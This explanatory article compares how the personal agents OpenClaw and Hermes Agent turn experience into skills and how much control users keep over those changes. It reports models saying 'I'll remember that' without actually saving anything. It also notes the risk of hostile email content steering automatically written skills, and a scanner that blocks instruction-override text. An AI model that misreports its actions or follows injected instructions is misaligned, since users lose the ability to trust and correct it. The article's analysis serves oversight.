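# User control and self-improvement in personal AI agents

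## What does it mean for a personal agent to learn?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person over a long period, using that person's files, accounts and messages. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it can read an inbox, move messages, write to people and keep to a schedule while its user sleeps. The two largest open-source examples, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, appeared within a few months of each other, with different ideas about where an agent's methods should come from. OpenClaw relied mainly on procedures that people wrote for it, while Hermes Agent writes procedures from its own work and revises them later.

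Suppose a parent wants an agent to go through the weekend's email every Monday, archive the newsletters, put anything from the children's school at the top of a short summary, and draft replies to urgent questions. OpenClaw's developers use similar examples. In OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, a guide from July 2026, a user asks for a procedure called "morning-catchup" to run a Monday inbox routine, and a release announcement that August describes an agent that watches for school emails and sends an alert about homework. On the first Monday the agent will probably get something wrong, and the parent will correct it. Learning here means that something from that correction remains after the conversation ends and changes what the agent does on later Mondays.

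### What "local" guarantees

Both programs are local agents, meaning that their software and files sit on hardware the user controls. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, described this as "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules" in the announcement published under the project's present name (OpenClaw, 2026). The same announcement lists a laptop, home server or VPS (a virtual server rented from a hosting company) as options, so "local" can include a machine in someone else's building.

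The language model often runs on a different computer from the rest of the agent. In MacStories' *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* (2026), a writer installed OpenClaw on a new Mac mini but still used 180 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter text) through Anthropic's paid connection to its models. In such a setup, any email the model works on goes to the provider. Learning can increase the amount of data sent. OpenClaw's *Self-learning* explains that the program now runs a background review, a separate model run that rereads a finished conversation and decides whether to save or change a procedure. This review sends the conversation's history to the same provider again. Users can avoid sending this data to a provider by running the model at home too, which OpenClaw supports, but they have to choose that option.

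Where the software runs doesn't limit what it can do either. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who pointed out that agents have to read files, use credentials and execute commands to be useful. An agent with the password to a mailbox can empty it as easily from a computer at home as from a data centre.

The user does have control of the agent's files. Its instructions, notes and procedures are in folders that the user can open, edit, copy and delete. This matters for learning because the user can read what the agent has learned, though users may not do so.

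### The harness and the model

The language model inside an agent takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. The software around it, which developers call the harness, gives it tools, files, memory and instructions.

*Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the cycle that both agents follow. The harness assembles a prompt from the agent's personality, instructions, available tools and skills, memory, stored information about the user, and the conversation so far. If the prompt is too long, the harness has the model summarise the older messages. The model then returns either a reply for the user or a request to use a tool or skill. If it returns a request, the harness carries it out, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a reply. A Monday inbox run might take one request to list the unread mail,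 a dozen to read individual messages, a few to archive some of them, and a final pass to write the summary.

Such a system can keep a lesson in the model's weights, in memory or in a skill.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. Changing them takes further training, which is not part of the everyday learning of OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. One sign of this is that users can easily move what the agents have learned. Nous Research, the laboratory that makes Hermes Agent, provides a migration tool that copies a user's OpenClaw skills into a Hermes folder and converts the memory files into Hermes's own entries. A user can also switch to a different company's model and keep every file, though the new model may interpret the same instructions differently and so behave differently. Hermes's runs can still contribute to changes in weights,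 but more slowly. Turing Post (2026), a newsletter about AI, notes that Hermes can record its runs in a form that researchers can use to train models, though turning those records into good training data takes more work.

Memory holds facts and preferences, such as the name of the school or the user's dislike of long summaries. According to Turing Post, the core of Hermes's memory is two small files with a combined limit of about 1,300 tokens. The harness loads the files when a session begins and freezes them, so a new note reaches the prompt only in a later session or after a rebuild.

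Skills hold procedures. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* says that "the user likes blue" belongs in memory, while a method for checking an animated image before publishing it belongs in a skill. Memory and skills overlap a little in practice. The DeepLearning.AI article describes one of Hermes's two memory files as a place for workflows and lessons learned, which is close to what a skill is for. But the harness loads memory every time, so memory has to stay short, whereas a skill can be pages long because the model opens it only for the right kind of task.

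### What a skill looks like

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devised the skill format that both agents use and published it as an open standard on December 18, 2025. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), by Anthropic's engineers, compares building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. A skill is a folder that must contain a text file named SKILL.md, with a name and description at the top and instructions below. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

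The standard leaves the body of the file open. Nous Research's *Skills System* recommends four headings, and a skill for the Monday routine could fill them like this:

```
---
name: monday-inbox
description: Sort Monday's email and draft urgent replies
---
# Monday inbox

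## When to Use
On Monday morning, or when the user asks for an email catch-up.

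## Procedure
1. List unread messages since Friday evening.
2. Archive newsletters and delivery notices.
3. Summarise the rest, with anything from the school first.
4. Draft replies to urgent questions. Do not send them.

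## Pitfalls
- The school writes from a no-reply address, so its messages
  look like newsletters. Check the sender before archiving.

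## Verification
Every message from step 1 is in the archive or in the summary.
```

Nothing in this file is program code in the usual sense. It is a page of English that a model reads and, usually, follows.

Under the Agent Skills standard, an agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup it loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md. While carrying out the instructions, it may open other files in the skill's folder or run a script from it. Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure and likens it to a manual with a table of contents, chapters and an appendix.

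This saves a considerable amount of text. OpenClaw's *Skills*, a documentation page from April 2026, gives the exact size of the first stage: 195 characters for the list as a whole, plus 97 characters for each skill, plus the length of that skill's name, description and file location. If those details take 150 characters per skill, a list of forty skills takes 195 + 40 × (97 + 150) = 10,075 characters, or about 2,500 tokens at the usual rough rate of four characters per token. A single SKILL.md can be longer than that entire list. Nous Research's software issues a warning when a SKILL.md passes about 24,000 characters, because the whole file stays in the model's working text for the rest of the session.

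Staged loading also gives the two parts of the file different functions. The description determines when the agent uses the procedure, and the body determines what the agent does then. Anthropic advises authors to take special care over the description because it controls when the procedure is used. If someone edited the description "Sort Monday's email" to "Sort email", the agent could start the procedure on a Thursday, even though none of the steps had changed.

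### Why a saved procedure is more than an answer

*SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of research on agent skills, formally defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, which returns 1 if the skill suits the agent's current observations and goal, and 0 if it does not. The policy π takes the observations and the history so far and returns the next action or a call to another skill. T is the termination condition, which determines whether the skill has finished, successfully or otherwise. R is the interface, the name and parameters by which the agent or another program can call the skill.

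The Monday file fits this loosely. Its description and "When to Use" section serve as C, the procedure and pitfalls make up π, and the verification step is closest to T. But all of these are sentences, so the model has to judge each time whether the condition holds and whether the job is done. Two runs of an unchanged skill can therefore differ.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish skills from tools, plans and stored observations. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, like a web search. A plan divides one task into steps and is not kept afterward. Stored observations record what happened. A skill persists across sessions and guides how the agent acts.

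A saved lesson matters more than a single action because it affects every later run that uses it. If the agent misfiles a message in one conversation, the parent has one misfiled message. But suppose the parent remarks that the gym's invoices need no attention, and the agent adds "archive invoices" to step 2. That lesson is too broad, and each later run that loads the skill will hide the plumber's invoice along with the gym's. Some of these runs happen with nobody present, since both programs can work on a timer. Correct lessons persist too, so the warning about the school's no-reply address needs to be written only once, and the parent never has to repeat it.

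The guidance on writing skills also makes them harder to check later. Nous Research wants a skill to capture "lessons, not logs", meaning a general rule with a short reason and no dates, quoted chat or account of the incident behind it. OpenClaw's May guide likewise rejects text that reads like a transcript. This advice is sensible, because an account of one incident does not give the agent a rule for the next. But a parent who opens the file in June finds "archive invoices" with perhaps a clause of explanation, and would have to search the old conversations to discover that the original remark was about a gym.

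### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. *Agents Unleashed*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes the program's purpose as managing calendars, summarising emails and sending reminders. The project was then called Clawd, until Anthropic's lawyers objected to the resemblance to Claude, and briefly Moltbot. By the end of January 2026, when Steinberger settled on the name OpenClaw, it had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and had drawn two million visitors in a week. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the program would continue in a foundation as an open-source project, with OpenAI's continued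 support.

Hermes Agent came out that same February. It was made by Nous Research, a New York laboratory founded in 2023 that had until then concentrated on openly available language models and ways to train them across scattered computers. Hermes does much of what OpenClaw does, through the same messaging apps, and is also free to use and modify. The slogan on Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page is "The Agent That Grows With You", and the agent is meant to turn finished work into skills without waiting for someone to write them. By June 2026, Turing Post reports, Hermes was handling 224 billion tokens a day on the model marketplace OpenRouter, against 186 billion for OpenClaw. Token counts are a poor measure of how many people use an agent, though, and some users complained that Hermes used more tokens than OpenClaw.

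### Control against learning

In spring 2026, as users began to move from OpenClaw to Hermes, commentators described the choice as one between explicit human control and autonomous learning. Turing Post wrote that OpenClaw's skills "are written and refined by humans, while Hermes forms them itself". It said OpenClaw felt like "your agent, under your rules", while Hermes felt like an agent that accumulated workflows. It recommended Hermes to readers who wanted a system that grew, and OpenClaw to those who wanted to shape the skills by hand.

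This was a fair account of how the two programs behaved by default, but a weaker account of what they could do. OpenClaw's April documentation already included an experimental add-on, off by default, that wrote skills from the agent's work, and OpenClaw has since made learning the default. Hermes has an approval gate, a setting that holds each proposed change until the user accepts it. A Hermes user who uses this setting can have more say over new skills than an OpenClaw user who keeps the current defaults. More learning therefore doesn't have to mean less control, and the argument combines at least four questions that can have separate answers.

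Skills differ in who writes them. The author may be the user, the agent, or a stranger whose skill the user installs from a public registry. But many skills have shared authorship. When a user asks OpenClaw for a morning-catchup skill, or points Hermes's "/learn" command at a folder of documents, the user decides what the skill covers and when to create it, and the agent writes the text. If the user never reads the result, it can hardly be called human-authored.

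Agents also differ in what they may change. An agent that edits only the skills it wrote itself leaves the parent's own instructions unchanged. Nous Research's Hermes agent can modify or delete any skill, and it can alter files in a folder shared with other programs unless the operating system forbids it. In OpenClaw, automatic learning can maintain skills that came out of OpenClaw's own workshop, but skills belonging to the user or to someone else stay under their owner's control.

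A change takes effect once the file has been edited and the running agent picks it up. The edit may happen immediately or only after someone approves it, and Hermes by default does not wait for approval. OpenClaw takes a snapshot of the available skills when a session starts, but by default it also monitors the skill folders, so an edited skill can reach the agent on the next turn of the same conversation. For the parent, this timing determines whether a mistaken rule is first applied next Monday or within the next minute.

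The last question is who can see a change and reverse it. When a background review changes a skill, OpenClaw now saves the previous version and shows an "Undo" button in its browser interface. Notices in chat apps are off by default. A parent who uses the agent only through Telegram can still say "undo" to restore the old skill, but first has to find out that it changed, and by then the change may already have caused a problem.

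## How does an agent turn experience into skills?

In Hermes Agent, the model may save a skill while working on the user's request, or a background review may save one afterwards. Either way, the skill is an ordinary SKILL.md file that later conversations can load.

### What prompts Hermes to save a skill

Every conversation begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. In Hermes, these include an instruction to record any substantial method that the model may need again. According to Nous Research, this applies when the model has worked out a procedure with several steps, when it has hit errors and found a way past them, or when the user has corrected its approach. Sorting the parent's Monday inbox could involve all three. The agent might settle on an order for sorting the mail, the mail service might reject a request to archive two hundred messages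 at once, and the parent might then tell the agent to put school news at the top.

The model judges each time whether a method is worth saving. Hermes has no numerical threshold for this, although some descriptions give one. *Hermes Learning Loop*, a guide from Use Apify for people who host the program themselves, used to give a confidence score of 0.7 as the trigger for saving a method. Use Apify withdrew the claim in September 2026 after checking it against Nous Research's documentation. Users therefore can't make Hermes more selective by raising a number, though they can change how often it reviews its work.

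A model can also say it has saved something when it hasn't. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, a guide to Hermes's memory files, explains that when an agent promises to remember something and then forgets it, the usual cause is that the model wrote "I'll remember that" without calling the tool that writes to the file. Small models, roughly those under 30 billion parameters, do this often. Saving a skill also depends on a tool call, so the user has to check that the file exists to be sure.

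### How the model writes and edits a skill

The agent manages its skills with the skill_manage tool. The tool's "create" action writes a new skill, "patch" changes an existing one, and "delete" removes one. The "write_file" and "remove_file" actions write and remove the templates, scripts and reference documents in a skill's folder.

To patch a file, the model normally supplies a passage from the current version and its replacement. It can also replace the whole file, but Nous Research prefers small edits because the request only has to include the changed words, which saves tokens. Small edits are also safer, as Nous Research found with Hermes's memory tool, which once had a "replace" action that overwrote a whole entry. Models used it to change a few words and deleted the other facts in the entry, so Nous Research removed the action.

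Nous Research's rule that skills hold "lessons, not logs" also means that each pitfall should appear once, next to the step it affects. For example, after wrongly archiving a message from the school, the agent might add "check the sender first, because the school writes from a no-reply address" to the archiving step.

When the model saves a skill, an automatic checker warns if the instructions are full of issue numbers, if the skill has more than 60 reference files, or if the main file is too long. These warnings never block a save. The checker also doesn't test whether a lesson is true, so the overly broad rule "archive invoices" would pass all three checks.

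### The background review

Hermes originally reminded the model to save things by adding notes to the user's messages. A user might type "fix this bug", and the model would receive that request followed by a note about saving the approach from the previous task. *feat* (teknium1, 2026), the request to change this part of the code, reported that these notes were in 43% of user messages. The model had to handle the new request and the old work at the same time. In March 2026, Hermes replaced the notes with a separate review that runs after the agent has answered.

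The review now runs about every ten agent turns. During a review, the model can use only the memory tool, the skill tool and tools for reading files, unless the user adds others. By default, then, it can't send an email or delete a message, but it can write an instruction that a later run with access to the mailbox will follow.

By default, the review uses the same model as the conversation and rereads the full history. A user can choose a cheaper model, which then receives the recent turns in full and a summary of the older ones. Nous Research found that this cut the cost of a review by a factor of about three to five, and the review still saved almost the same skills. A review may send the history to the model several times, which adds to the cost. Hermes limits the total text sent in one review to three quarters of the model's context window (the most text the model can take in at once)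 or 600,000 tokens, whichever is smaller.

When a user runs the model through Hermes's own local server, Hermes delays the review until the machine is idle, or for half an hour at most, because a review could occupy a home computer's graphics chip for minutes. Closing the program before the review starts discards it, and the lesson may be lost.

The review's instructions also affect how much it saves. BestHub's *What the Agent Does While Idle* quotes a version that ranks the user's corrections and expressions of frustration first, then new techniques, then missing or faulty skills. That version included the line "A pass that does nothing is a missed learning opportunity, not a neutral outcome." This makes Hermes less likely to overlook a useful correction, but it also encourages the model to find a lesson in a conversation that had none. For example, a passing remark about one gym's invoices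 could become a rule for all invoices.

When the review changes something, Hermes by default posts a short line in the chat, such as "Skill 'monday-inbox' patched". A more detailed setting adds a preview of the old and new text. Turning off the notices doesn't stop the changes. To stop them, the user has to disable automatic reviews or switch on the approval gate. With automatic reviews disabled, the user can still start a review with the command "/refine".

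### Which skills the review may change

The review may edit any skill it learns from, including skills the user wrote by hand, skills that came with Hermes, and skills installed from the internet. Nous Research's *Curator*, a guide to the program's skill maintenance, states this and includes pinned skills, which the user has marked for protection. An earlier line in the guide calls pinned skills "off-limits" to the skill tool, but the detailed section on pinning clarifies that a pin prevents deletion and still allows patches and edits.

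Nous Research lets the agent edit skills it didn't write so that a lesson goes into the skill that governs the task. Suppose the parent wrote the Monday inbox skill and later corrected the agent about the school's address. If the agent could edit only its own files, it would have to put the correction in a second skill, and a future run might load one without the other. Editing the parent's file keeps the instructions together. But the parent can then no longer assume that the file contains only what they wrote. The agent could even change the line "Do not send them", which keeps urgent replies as drafts.

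The review can archive only unpinned skills that the Curator manages. During a conversation, the agent can delete a wider range of skills, but not pinned ones.

After an edit to an installed skill, Hermes treats the skill as locally modified and stops replacing it with newer versions from its author. This protects what the agent learned, but the user no longer automatically receives the author's corrections.

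### How the Curator removes old skills

An agent that regularly saves skills will accumulate many, some nearly identical. Hermes has a maintenance program for this problem called the Curator, which Nous Research introduced in a release on April 30, 2026. The release notes appear in *chore(deps): update dependency nousresearch/hermes-agent to v2026.4.30* (2026).

The Curator counts how often the agent opened each tracked skill, how often the harness loaded it into a prompt, and how often the skill tool changed it. It also records when each of these events last happened. A maintenance run starts once seven days have passed since the previous run and the agent has been idle for two hours. On a new installation, the Curator waits a week before its first run so the user has time to look through the skills.

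Each run applies fixed rules, without a model. The Curator changes a skill from "active" to "stale" after 14 days without use and moves it to an archive folder after 30. The user can restore it with one command.

The Curator's current defaults are 14 and 30 days, which appear in both the guide's list of settings and its account of a run. Some descriptions give 30 and 90 days, the defaults Nous Research set when the Curator launched, and one outdated line in the guide still has them. The command "hermes curator status" shows the values on a particular installation.

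"Stale" here means unused, not out of date. If a website changes its layout, a skill for using that site may fail every day and still count as active because the agent keeps loading it. But Hermes would archive a good skill for preparing a yearly tax return long before the next return was due. It makes an exception for skills named in a scheduled job, so a skill for a Monday routine stays available even if the user pauses the job for a few months.

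By default, the Curator manages only skills that the background review created. If the model saves a skill during a conversation, or in response to the "/learn" command, Hermes treats the skill as the user's and doesn't archive it automatically. The guide's sample status report lists 43 managed skills and 112 unmanaged ones. Users can add unmanaged skills to the Curator, but Hermes doesn't select them automatically.

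A second kind of maintenance merges skills that overlap. A model reads the managed skills and decides whether to keep, patch, or archive each one, or combine it with others under a broader heading. This usually takes 50 to 100 calls to the model. Nous Research now leaves merging off by default because it is expensive and can rearrange much of the library at once. Hermes saves a copy of the live skills before merging.

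Merging skills could reduce duplication, but it can also discard the detail that made a narrow skill useful. In CodeCut's hands-on test, *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, the tester added three skills for cleaning data tables and asked for a preview of the merges. The model proposed putting all three into an existing, more general skill. The grouping was sensible, but the preview produced no merged file, so the tester could not check whether the merged skill would keep the specific instructions.

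Neither usage counts nor a model's opinion of the text establishes whether a skill helps. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, tried to measure this directly. They trained one model to add, edit and delete skills while a second, unchanged model used those skills on a series of related tasks. The main part of the first model's reward was the success rate on all tasks after the first:

r_task = (number of successes on tasks 2 to n) / (n − 1)

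The first task doesn't count because the skill library is still empty. In a series of ten tasks, six successes among the last nine would give a reward of 6/9. Smaller rewards encouraged valid edits, useful content and brevity. The method needs groups of similar tasks with clear outcomes, and Ouyang and colleagues used simulated household chores, online shopping and reasoning problems. Tasks in a personal inbox rarely have such clear outcomes. If the agent archives an important invoice and the parent never notices, the run looks like a success.

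### One task through the loop

CodeCut's test is the most detailed public example of Hermes saving a skill without being asked. The tester ran a 30-billion-parameter model on a laptop and gave Hermes a small table of customers with regions such as "North", spending figures such as "1,200", and some empty cells. A short program was supposed to learn from this table which customers had converted, but it stopped with an error because it could not turn "North" into a number.

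The tester asked Hermes to keep running and fixing the program until it trained successfully and printed an accuracy. Over 14 tool calls, Hermes inspected the data, removed the commas from the numbers, filled the empty cells and converted the regions to numbers. It then reported an accuracy of 1.0 and said it had saved a skill for cleaning data, although the request hadn't mentioned skills.

The test supports the claim that Hermes can recognise a reusable procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure was good. The original program measured accuracy on its training rows instead of on rows held back for testing, so a model could score perfectly by fitting the quirks of the training rows. The part of the skill that CodeCut published doesn't mention holding rows back, so an agent following it could repeat the mistake. Much of the published advice is also very general, such as "Use the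 right encoding strategy for each column", which a capable coding model probably doesn't need to be told.

CodeCut did not report a second run, but two other examples show how Hermes reuses a skill. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Deploy Self-Evolving Agents for Faster, More Secure Research with a Hermes Agent*, a user asks for a daily digest of software issues, and the first answer has the wrong format. The user asks for exactly five issues and three discussions, each with a link and a line on why it matters, then tells Hermes to use that format every day. Hermes saves a skill. The user then rebuilds the agent from a saved copy and requests the digest in a new conversation, and Hermes still uses the format. Because the user asked Hermes to remember the format, this example shows reuse more than unprompted learning.

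In a test by Use Apify, Hermes took 6 minutes 14 seconds to prepare a weekly summary of customer records without a skill. A second run, with the skill it had learned, took 2 minutes 7 seconds, or 66% less. The skill supplied steps that Hermes had earlier had to find by trial and error. Use Apify then broadened the skill's description, and the next run took 1 minute 49 seconds. The 18-second improvement may be ordinary variation, since the description mainly affects whether the model opens a skill, and Hermes had already used this one. Use Apify measured each version once and warns against relying on the numbers.

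None of these examples includes Hermes patching its own skill after a later failure. An invented continuation of CodeCut's test shows how that would work. Suppose the next table comes from a German office, where "1.200,50" means one thousand two hundred and a half. Hermes follows its earlier method and removes the comma, which turns the figure into 1.20050. The program runs without an error, but the user notices that a large customer seems to have spent about one euro. After the correction, the model could request this edit:

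```
action: patch
name: data-cleaning-for-machine-learning
old_string: Convert formatted text values into numeric columns.
new_string: Convert formatted text values into numeric columns.
  First check whether commas mark thousands or decimals, because
  removing a decimal comma changes the value without an error.
```

The harness replaces the old sentence with the new one and records the change in the skill's history. Later runs that load the skill will check the number format.

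The same correction could have produced a worse patch. "Treat commas as decimal points" also fits the German table, but it would turn the original "1,200" into 1.2. A single correction shows that the old rule failed, but several new rules often fit it. The user would have to read the patch, or wait for another American table, to find out which rule Hermes had adopted.

### Testing many versions of a skill

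Another approach is to test different versions of a skill on a set of cases before using any of them. SourcePulse's *hermes-agent-self-evolution by NousResearch* describes a separate Nous Research project that does this. The person running it selects a skill, such as one for reviewing code, and supplies either invented cases or records of earlier sessions. The software then looks for wording that scores higher. So far it works only on skill files, but Nous Research plans to extend it to tool descriptions, parts of the system prompt and the tools' code.

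The project uses DSPy and an optimiser called GEPA, short for "Genetic-Pareto". DSPy lets a developer specify what an AI program should do, supply examples and have an optimiser improve the prompt. According to Learn Agentic's *What Are Self-Evolving Agents?*, a developer who changes the model or adds examples runs the optimisation again instead of adjusting the wording by hand.

GEPA starts with an existing text and runs it on some of the cases. A language model reads what happened, including errors and other feedback, and proposes a revised text. GEPA tests the revision and keeps it as a candidate if the results improve. It then repeats the process, starting from one of the candidates. "Genetic" in the name refers to this cycle of variation and selection.

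"Pareto" refers to how GEPA chooses among candidates. Suppose version A of the inbox skill scores 0.9 on newsletters, 0.9 on delivery notices and 0.2 on school emails, while version B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. A method that kept only the version with the best average would discard B, which averages 0.60 against A's 0.67. GEPA keeps both because each is the best on at least one kind of email, and later revisions can build on either.

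This process produces text the user can read. *Hermes Agent Self Evolution*, a set of notes on the project, describes a final "PR step" in which the new text goes into a pull request for a person to review.

 The reviewer can compare the old and new wording, reject the change, or restore the earlier file later.

Testing on many cases also protects against rules that are too broad. If the test set includes a plumber's invoice that needs attention, a skill that archives every invoice will score lower. But GEPA can respond only to problems that appear in the cases and affect the score. Invented cases may leave out what is unusual about one family's mail. Real sessions include those details but seldom come with a record of what the agent should have done.

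### Updating the model's weights

The background review writes skills and memory, and GEPA revises text. Hermes doesn't retrain its language model, as Udemy also points out in its introduction to the program, though people sometimes take "self-improving" to mean that it does. If a user deletes a learned skill, the model's weights hold no copy of it.

Two research systems update weights from an agent's everyday work. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects OpenClaw to a server that runs and trains the model. The server uses the user's next message as evidence of whether the previous answer was good. For example, the answer was probably good if the parent replies "that worked", and probably not if the parent asks the same question again.

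A separate judging model uses this evidence to rate each answer several times as +1 (good), −1 (bad) or 0 (unclear), and the majority rating becomes the reward. Training then makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

Some replies also explain what the agent should have done, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judging model condenses such a reply into a hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and recalculates how likely the agent's model is to choose each token of its original answer. Suppose the model gave the word "archive" a probability of 0.6 without the hint and 0.1 with it. The difference in log-probability is ln(0.1) − ln(0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes "archive" less likely in that situation even without the hint.

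Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in one training objective:

L = w_RL × L_GRPO + w_OPD × L_OPD

L_GRPO is the loss based on the overall score, L_OPD is the loss based on the hint, and the two w terms set their relative importance. Hints contain more information than scores but are available for fewer answers. To keep training stable, the system chooses hints that don't move the model too far from its existing predictions, and it limits the effect of any one token. Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated users, and the model learned their preferences within about ten sessions.

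*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen et al., 2026) combines weight updates with readable skills. The agent is defined as M = (θ, S), where θ is the model's weights and S is its collection of skills. When enough failures accumulate, a language model analyzes them and writes new skills, which take effect immediately. The system updates the weights later, once it has collected enough further runs. It uses LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model.

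Installing the new weights briefly interrupts the agent, so MetaClaw trains while the user is away. It treats the user as away during their chosen sleep hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in their Google Calendar. It also discards runs from before the latest change to the skills, because training on them could penalise the model for a mistake that a new skill had already corrected.

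Weight updates can teach habits that are hard to express as instructions, and they don't take up space in the prompt. But the user can't find a lesson by reading the weights. If the judging model mistakes a follow-up question for a complaint, the error becomes a slight change across many numbers, whereas in a skill it would be a sentence that someone could delete. An operator who kept an earlier copy of the weights can restore it, but that also removes every useful lesson learned since.

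Training also affects where the user's data goes. OpenClaw-RL sends conversations to its training server, and MetaClaw trains in the cloud. A user with suitable hardware could run OpenClaw-RL's server at home, but would still need a model whose weights they can change.

MetaClaw both stores skills and trains the model, which makes a mistake harder to undo completely. The parent could find "archive invoices" among the agent's skills and remove it. But if the model had already trained on runs that followed that rule, the agent might keep archiving invoices.

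## How did OpenClaw move from human-written skills to learning by default?

In OpenClaw's first months, people wrote the skills and the agent followed them. A parent who wanted a Monday inbox routine could write a SKILL.md file or install someone else's from ClawHub, the project's public registry. VoltAgent, which maintains a list of OpenClaw skills, reported 5,705 community-built skills on ClawHub on February 7, 2026. When a routine went wrong, people usually fixed it by editing the file.

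An agent can also learn through an installed skill. *Claw Self-Improvement*, by the ClawHub user paul-tian, makes the agent log errors and corrections in a folder and copy the patterns that prove useful into a separate file. By default, it does not change the workspace's other instructions.

During 2026 OpenClaw's developers built learning into the program itself, and they changed the defaults several times.

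| 2026 | Background learning | When a learned change takes effect | Reviewing a change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Off by default | After approval | Default |
| June and July | Off by default | After someone applies a proposal | Default |
| August 30 | On by default | Immediately | Optional |
| September | On by default | Immediately, often with no saved earlier version | Optional |
| October 15 (beta) | On by default | Immediately, with undo | Not available |
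| Late November | On by default | Immediately, with undo | Optional |

### May: an experiment

The first Skill Workshop was an add-on that came with OpenClaw but was off until the user enabled it. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin*, a May 2026 guide, labels it experimental and describes three ways it could learn.

The model could propose a skill during a conversation. The software could also look for phrases such as "next time" and "from now on" in the user's messages, without calling a model. If the parent wrote "From now on, put the school's emails first", the software would turn that instruction into a proposed skill. It had ready-made names for a few topics, such as animated images and screenshots, and would have filed this one under "learned-workflows".

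Finally, a reviewing model could reread recent work, with default thresholds of 15 successful turns and 8 tool calls. A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. The reviewer saw the last 12,000 characters of the conversation and up to 12 existing skills. It had no tools and could propose only one change.

By default, all these changes waited for approval. Skill Workshop wrote to the same workspace folder that held the user's own skills and could add to existing ones, so the approval gate was the main thing that kept the parent's hand-written instructions unchanged.

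A user could switch to automatic writes, but a scanner still blocked text that told the agent to ignore its instructions, ran a downloaded script directly, or appeared to send secrets over the network. It only warned about broad file-deletion commands.

OpenClaw advised against automatic writes when the model "frequently handles hostile web/email content". An agent that sorts a family's inbox reads messages from strangers every day, so the warning applied to one of the program's most ordinary uses.

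### June and July: proposals first

By the end of May, OpenClaw had rebuilt the feature around proposals. A proposal was a complete draft of a skill, saved as PROPOSAL.md instead of SKILL.md so that the agent would not load it. Someone had to apply the proposal before it became a live skill.

In a June 3 blog post, OpenClaw's developers said they wanted this step because a bad skill can carry its mistake into later work, while a user can ignore one bad answer. They also expected most drafts to need small repairs. In their example, a user asks the agent to make a weekly inbox routine reusable, reads the draft, and asks for a rule about important senders before telling the agent to use it. For each proposal, the browser interface offered "Use it", "Tweak it" and "Skip it".

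The argument is sound, because if the parent catches "archive invoices" in a draft, no invoice goes missing. But it only supports checking a skill before its next use, which the parent could also do after the agent has saved it. The risk of checking later is that the agent may use the skill within minutes. Whether people check carefully in either case is a separate question.

When the agent proposed an update to a skill, OpenClaw also recorded a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the existing file's contents. If the skill changed before the user approved the update, the hash no longer matched and OpenClaw marked the proposal as stale. When a proposal was applied, OpenClaw ran the scanner again and saved the information needed to restore the old file. Skill Workshop could update the user's workspace skills, but not skills from ClawHub or those that came with the program.

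In July, learning from finished conversations was still off by default. OpenClaw promised that the feature, then named self-learning, would not "silently change agent behavior". When a user turned it on, OpenClaw reviewed any successful turn with at least ten model iterations (passes through the harness's cycle of prompt and response). The reviewer read up to 60,000 characters, five times the May limit, but only from the latest turn. It could create or revise one proposal but not apply it.

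Users who didn't want continuous reviews could ask OpenClaw to search their old conversations instead. Each search covered up to 20 substantial sessions and produced at most three proposals. According to OpenClaw, the /learn command also produced a proposal, so users still had a draft to accept even when they had directly asked the agent to learn something.

However, one default had already become looser. In June, the user saw an approval request when the agent tried to apply a proposal during a conversation. Under the July default, the agent the parent was talking to could apply a proposal without a separate confirmation, though the background reviewer still could not apply any. The August release notes list this change as the removal of "redundant" approval prompts.

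### August: learning by default

OpenClaw changed the default in version 2026.8.1, which it announced as OpenClaw 2.0 on August 30. The release notes on skills, *v2026.8.1*, include the entry "Make self-learning automatic by default". New and unconfigured installations started in "auto" mode, which let the agent create and change learned skills without asking. Users who had already chosen a setting kept it.

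The word "unconfigured" in the notes could include people who had never touched the setting. If it does, the upgrade moved them from the old default of "off" to "auto".

The release also offered "propose", which queued changes for review, and "off". In all three modes, /learn still produced a proposal. A model now made every decision about what to learn, replacing the phrase matching from May. The notes list this change as a fix that also stopped the program from copying users' chat messages word for word into skills.

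The maintainers gave no reason for the new default in these notes, and their release announcement didn't mention it. The release was very large, with over 16,000 proposed code changes from 933 contributors, and the announcement concentrated on easier installation and a rebuilt browser app. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026), published the next day, warned about the new storage format, shared sessions and the limits of the private mode, but not about learning. A user could have read both and upgraded without knowing that the agent might now write its own instructions.

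The nearest thing to an explanation came in September, when OpenClaw published a guide with a section titled "Why auto is safe to default". It gave four grounds:

- The review's file tools worked only inside the folder for learned skills.
- The review had no more permissions than the conversation it came from.
- The review ran separately, so the user never waited for it.
- The reviewing model read the relevant files in full and checked its own edits.

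These are reasons to expect limited damage, but they don't explain why learning without review is better than learning with it. They also don't answer the June argument, because a wrong rule inside the permitted folder still affects every run that uses it. The guide acknowledged that an agent "can make an incorrect edit" and recommended "propose" to anyone who wanted a person to review every lesson.

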